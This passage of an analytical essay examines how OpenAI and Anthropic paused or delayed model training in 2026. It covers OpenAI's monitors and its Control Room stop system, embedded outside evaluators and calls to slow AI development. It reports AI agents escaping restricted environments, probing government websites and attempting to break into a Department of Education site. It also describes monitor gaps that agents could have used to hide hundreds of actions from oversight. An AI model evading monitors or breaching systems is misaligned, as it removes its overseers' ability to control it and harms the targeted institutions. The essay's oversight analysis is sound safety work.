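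Reports disagree about when the September pause began. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced Model Training After Security Overhaul* quotes OpenAI's count of 11 days to 1 October, which matches the 20 September start date in The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. NDTV dates the incident to 2 September, which would make the pause 29 days long, but the date is probably a misprint for 20 September. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report, places the decision on 25 September, hours after the disclosure about government websites. OpenAI may have stopped the affected work on the 20th and announced or widened the pause on the 25th. In that case the full pause lasted six days.

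None of these stops was complete. During the August pause, smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI said the new security measures had caused great cost and delay. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the July attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

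Unlike the Washington Metro's return to manual driving, a training pause also doesn't give work back to people, because nobody can train a large model by hand. When a laboratory stops training, the work waits, as share trading does in a halt. People can regain authority only over whether the work starts, whether it continues and what the finished model may do.

### From paging staff to stopping automatically

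In August OpenAI gave its staff some of that authority. Software would scan a model's internal activity as it ran and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which were supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerned a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system would page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expected them to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

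This is a real operator's role, since people watch the work and can halt it, but it is slow. If both steps take the full time, an hour passes before anyone stops the model, which is longer than Knight Capital's router ran out of control. However, the rule favours stopping when staff are unsure, and Knight's staff had no instruction to do that.

By November OpenAI had given more of this role to software. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a central system called Control Room. The software running a model must get permission from Control Room before the model produces any output, and Control Room refuses if someone or something has stopped that job. Stopping a model takes at most 35 seconds from the decision, and OpenAI said it wanted to cut this to zero. If Control Room fails, every request is blocked until it works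 again.

A monitor, a second model that follows what the first one does during training, can now order a stop without paging people first. Staff may still have a role at OpenAI, and the 35 seconds can't be compared directly with the 30 minutes, because the first is how long a stop takes to take effect and the second is how long people have to decide. But within three months of writing a rule that relied on people to stop a model, the company had software that could do it without them.

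In August, OpenAI said it expected models "to soon drive most security work, including defending against other models". In September, as part of its response to agents getting out of its restricted environments, it set teams of agents to look for ways out, and it fixed the weaknesses they found before it resumed training.

Keeping people out of the decision is defensible when agents act in seconds, and it follows Bainbridge's advice on fast failures. However, METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research found several weaknesses in the monitors during a pilot review of OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

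OpenAI also estimated that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers, so the company would save money by reducing it. IT Brief UK reported that after an earlier pause in internal use of a model, OpenAI began with deliberately conservative controls and later tuned them to interrupt less. The change may have been sensible, since people learn to ignore a system that raises too many false alarms. It could also be the first step of the drift that Rasmussen described. An outsider would need the alarm records to tell which.

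### Sorting the new conditions

| Condition | Kind | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger isolation of test and training environments (OpenAI) | Automated control | Design and maintain it |
| No internet access during training of the most advanced models (OpenAI) | Automated control | Decide when to lift it |
| Monitors and Control Room (OpenAI) | Automated control | Can also order a stop |
| Staff paged after a serious alert (OpenAI) | Approval step, after an alarm | Must find the alarm false or pause the work |
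| Approved safety case for every agent job (OpenAI) | Approval step | Approve the case |
| METR and others inside the laboratories (both companies) | Outside evaluators | Investigate and publish |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled product | Decide not to release it |
| 14-day wait before a new model helps to build its successors (Anthropic) | None of these | Decide how long it lasts |

A safety case is a documented argument that an activity is acceptably safe. Requiring one for each agent job gives people a say before the job begins but apparently not over each action within it, as with Amazon's peer review.

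The strictest remaining limit is that the models train without internet access. They practise on stored copies of web pages, which OpenAI called the responsible approach given the current state of research and security. The pause has not fully ended on this one point, though OpenAI could restore access once it judges its safeguards good enough.

GPT-6.1 Astra was to succeed GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, but it performed worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Exame summarised. OpenAI cancelled it, which shows that the company was willing to give up a product, a bigger sacrifice than an 11-day delay. But the cancellation did not give users of the existing model any more control, and OpenAI could release a different successor at any time.

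### Evaluators with desks and laptops

The two companies also promised to let outsiders see more of their work. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI laboratories, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access".

Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-level access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI named four organisations a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

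| Evaluator and host | Size or length | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No veto; METR can publicly dispute redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Narrow review | Biological and chemical weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models work against their safeguards | Two reports, with confidential details redacted |
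| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments | The largest reinforcement learning run; the monitors | After redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | After redaction |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers on site | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's staff; some findings public |

Most of these evaluators provide oversight but are not operators, because they study records, test models and report their findings, usually after the work is over. If six METR employees had been at OpenAI in July, they might have noticed beforehand that monitoring did not cover every run, and could have explained the failure afterwards. The published arrangements would not have let them stop the agents.

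Goodfire's researchers come closest to being operators. If they watch training runs as they happen and OpenAI's staff act on what they see, the researchers are doing part of an operator's job. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the help but thought the arrangement looked like contract work for OpenAI.

Anthropic compared its scheme to the inspectors that bank regulators station permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Bank inspectors aren't operators either, since they don't approve each loan. But they work for a regulator with legal powers, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. The laboratories choose their evaluators, and CNA reported that experts see this as a threat to the evaluators' independence.

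Critics said OpenAI's version fell short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors have narrow assignments and no access to the internal messaging system. She said only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo can't publish what it learns from those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

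Three safety employees whom OpenAI had fired also said they feared the company was retreating from its commitment. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the July attack. Most of the limits they criticised are in the published terms, so readers can confirm them even though former employees may have grievances. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's access as "scoped". Apollo did win the right to explain publicly what it could not examine, so readers of its reports should be able to judge how much the limits matter.

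Outside evaluation, like the SEC's market access rule, was an idea already available when failures made it urgent. METR had run a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI before the incidents, described in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Outside evaluators then got deeper access, at least at Anthropic.

### Calls to slow down

Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed embedded evaluators, also called for slower AI development. Researchers were warning at the time that AI systems able to improve themselves could become hard to monitor and control. Clark reported that about 1,337 employees of the leading laboratories later signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories, who include chief scientists and co-founders,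 asked for the means to slow down, which is a smaller request than an immediate pause.

The main argument for pausing together is competition. According to a report summarised by Fudan University, a laboratory that pauses alone falls behind commercially and technically while achieving much less for safety. The report therefore proposed a pause that would take effect only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions, with checks on compliance. Cruise had faced the same problem of falling behind during a pause.

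In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a common ceiling on how capable models may become until laboratories can monitor them better. Companies would have to agree on how to measure capability. One candidate is how well a model predicts the next piece of text, which OpenAI tracks on a fixed sample of its own code. Exame noted that each laboratory uses different data and that later training can make a model more capable without changing its score. Pachocki recommended combining several measures. No company has agreed to a ceiling.

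Opponents thought a general slowdown unnecessary or harmful. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pointed to his company's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His example suggests that a company can hold back a product without a common rule, but it is little evidence of what a company would do if waiting meant losing its lead to a competitor.

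On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits the companies to working with independent outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presented its November assessments partly as a way of keeping that commitment. The accord gives the evaluators some political backing, but they can still approve a system in which no person authorises the agents' actions.

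### A delay with no incident behind it

Anthropic announced the longest of the delays in training on 30 November. Amodei wrote that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, and that the delay "was not caused by any safety-related incidents", according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). The company had used the time to fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its systems. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving models' capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were making the same move.

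This transfer of staff is the measure that most resembles bringing people back, because it raises the number of people working on safety. But most of them will presumably build safeguards, and only those who monitor models at work or authorise their actions would count as operators. Smaller research projects continued during the delay, so AI development at the company did not stop.

Anthropic also introduced the 14-day wait before it uses a new model to develop later ones. The rule as reported doesn't prevent older models from doing that work in the meantime, so people won't necessarily do more of it. The wait is less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei himself recommends. UNN attributed the difference to pressure from investors and competitors, which is plausible, since Anthropic had listed its shares on the stock market 11 days earlier. Amodei said the company might lengthen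 the wait.

He also wanted Congress to make such measures compulsory, because voluntary ones would not reach every company. His proposals include public reporting of serious incidents, embedded assessors, tests by government agencies or licensed organisations, and a regulator that could ban the release of a model that is too dangerous. That power would create a legally binding approval step, but only for releases, so it would not have covered the agents in July, which were still inside OpenAI.

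California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A judgment or settlement that required people to approve certain actions could have a lasting effect, as the Michigan ruling may have had, but the case has only begun.

### What a few months of record can show

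OpenAI's two training stops were pauses, because training resumed after two weeks and after 11 days. In September the company said it expected to "hit pause" again. Even with repeated pauses, agents might do more each year if OpenAI expands their work between pauses by more than it cuts back during them.

It is too early to know if the newer measures will last. Staff have been on call for serious alerts only since the summer, METR's team arrived at Anthropic in October, and the Apollo and Transluce projects have fixed terms of four months and six weeks. The critics will have been partly wrong if OpenAI renews those contracts and widens the access. If the evaluators leave on schedule and nobody replaces them, the companies will have admitted outsiders only temporarily, which would be little evidence either way about whether human operators are returning.

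The laboratories also supply most of the evidence about themselves. OpenAI counted the days of its pause and reported that its own monitor had caught the September incident. Anthropic decided what counted as a vulnerability, and outsiders have only Amodei's word that no incident prompted the November delay. Both companies have reasons to want to look careful, since OpenAI faces a lawsuit and Anthropic has new shareholders. They may still be telling the truth, and they have disclosed incidents voluntarily.

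Independent accounts have tended to include additional problems. METR and Redwood found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. The evaluator Transluce reported that agents, apparently from OpenAI, had tried and failed to break into a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when the Associated Press reported it. California's count of 80 incidents was prepared for a lawsuit, so it needs checking too. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of whether OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception. The results could show how far to trust the company's figures.

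The laboratories could publish better evidence on whether people are gaining authority over the agents or only receiving alerts. Control Room gives every research job an identifier, so OpenAI could report each month how many jobs a person refused to approve, how many a person stopped and how many the monitor stopped without a person.
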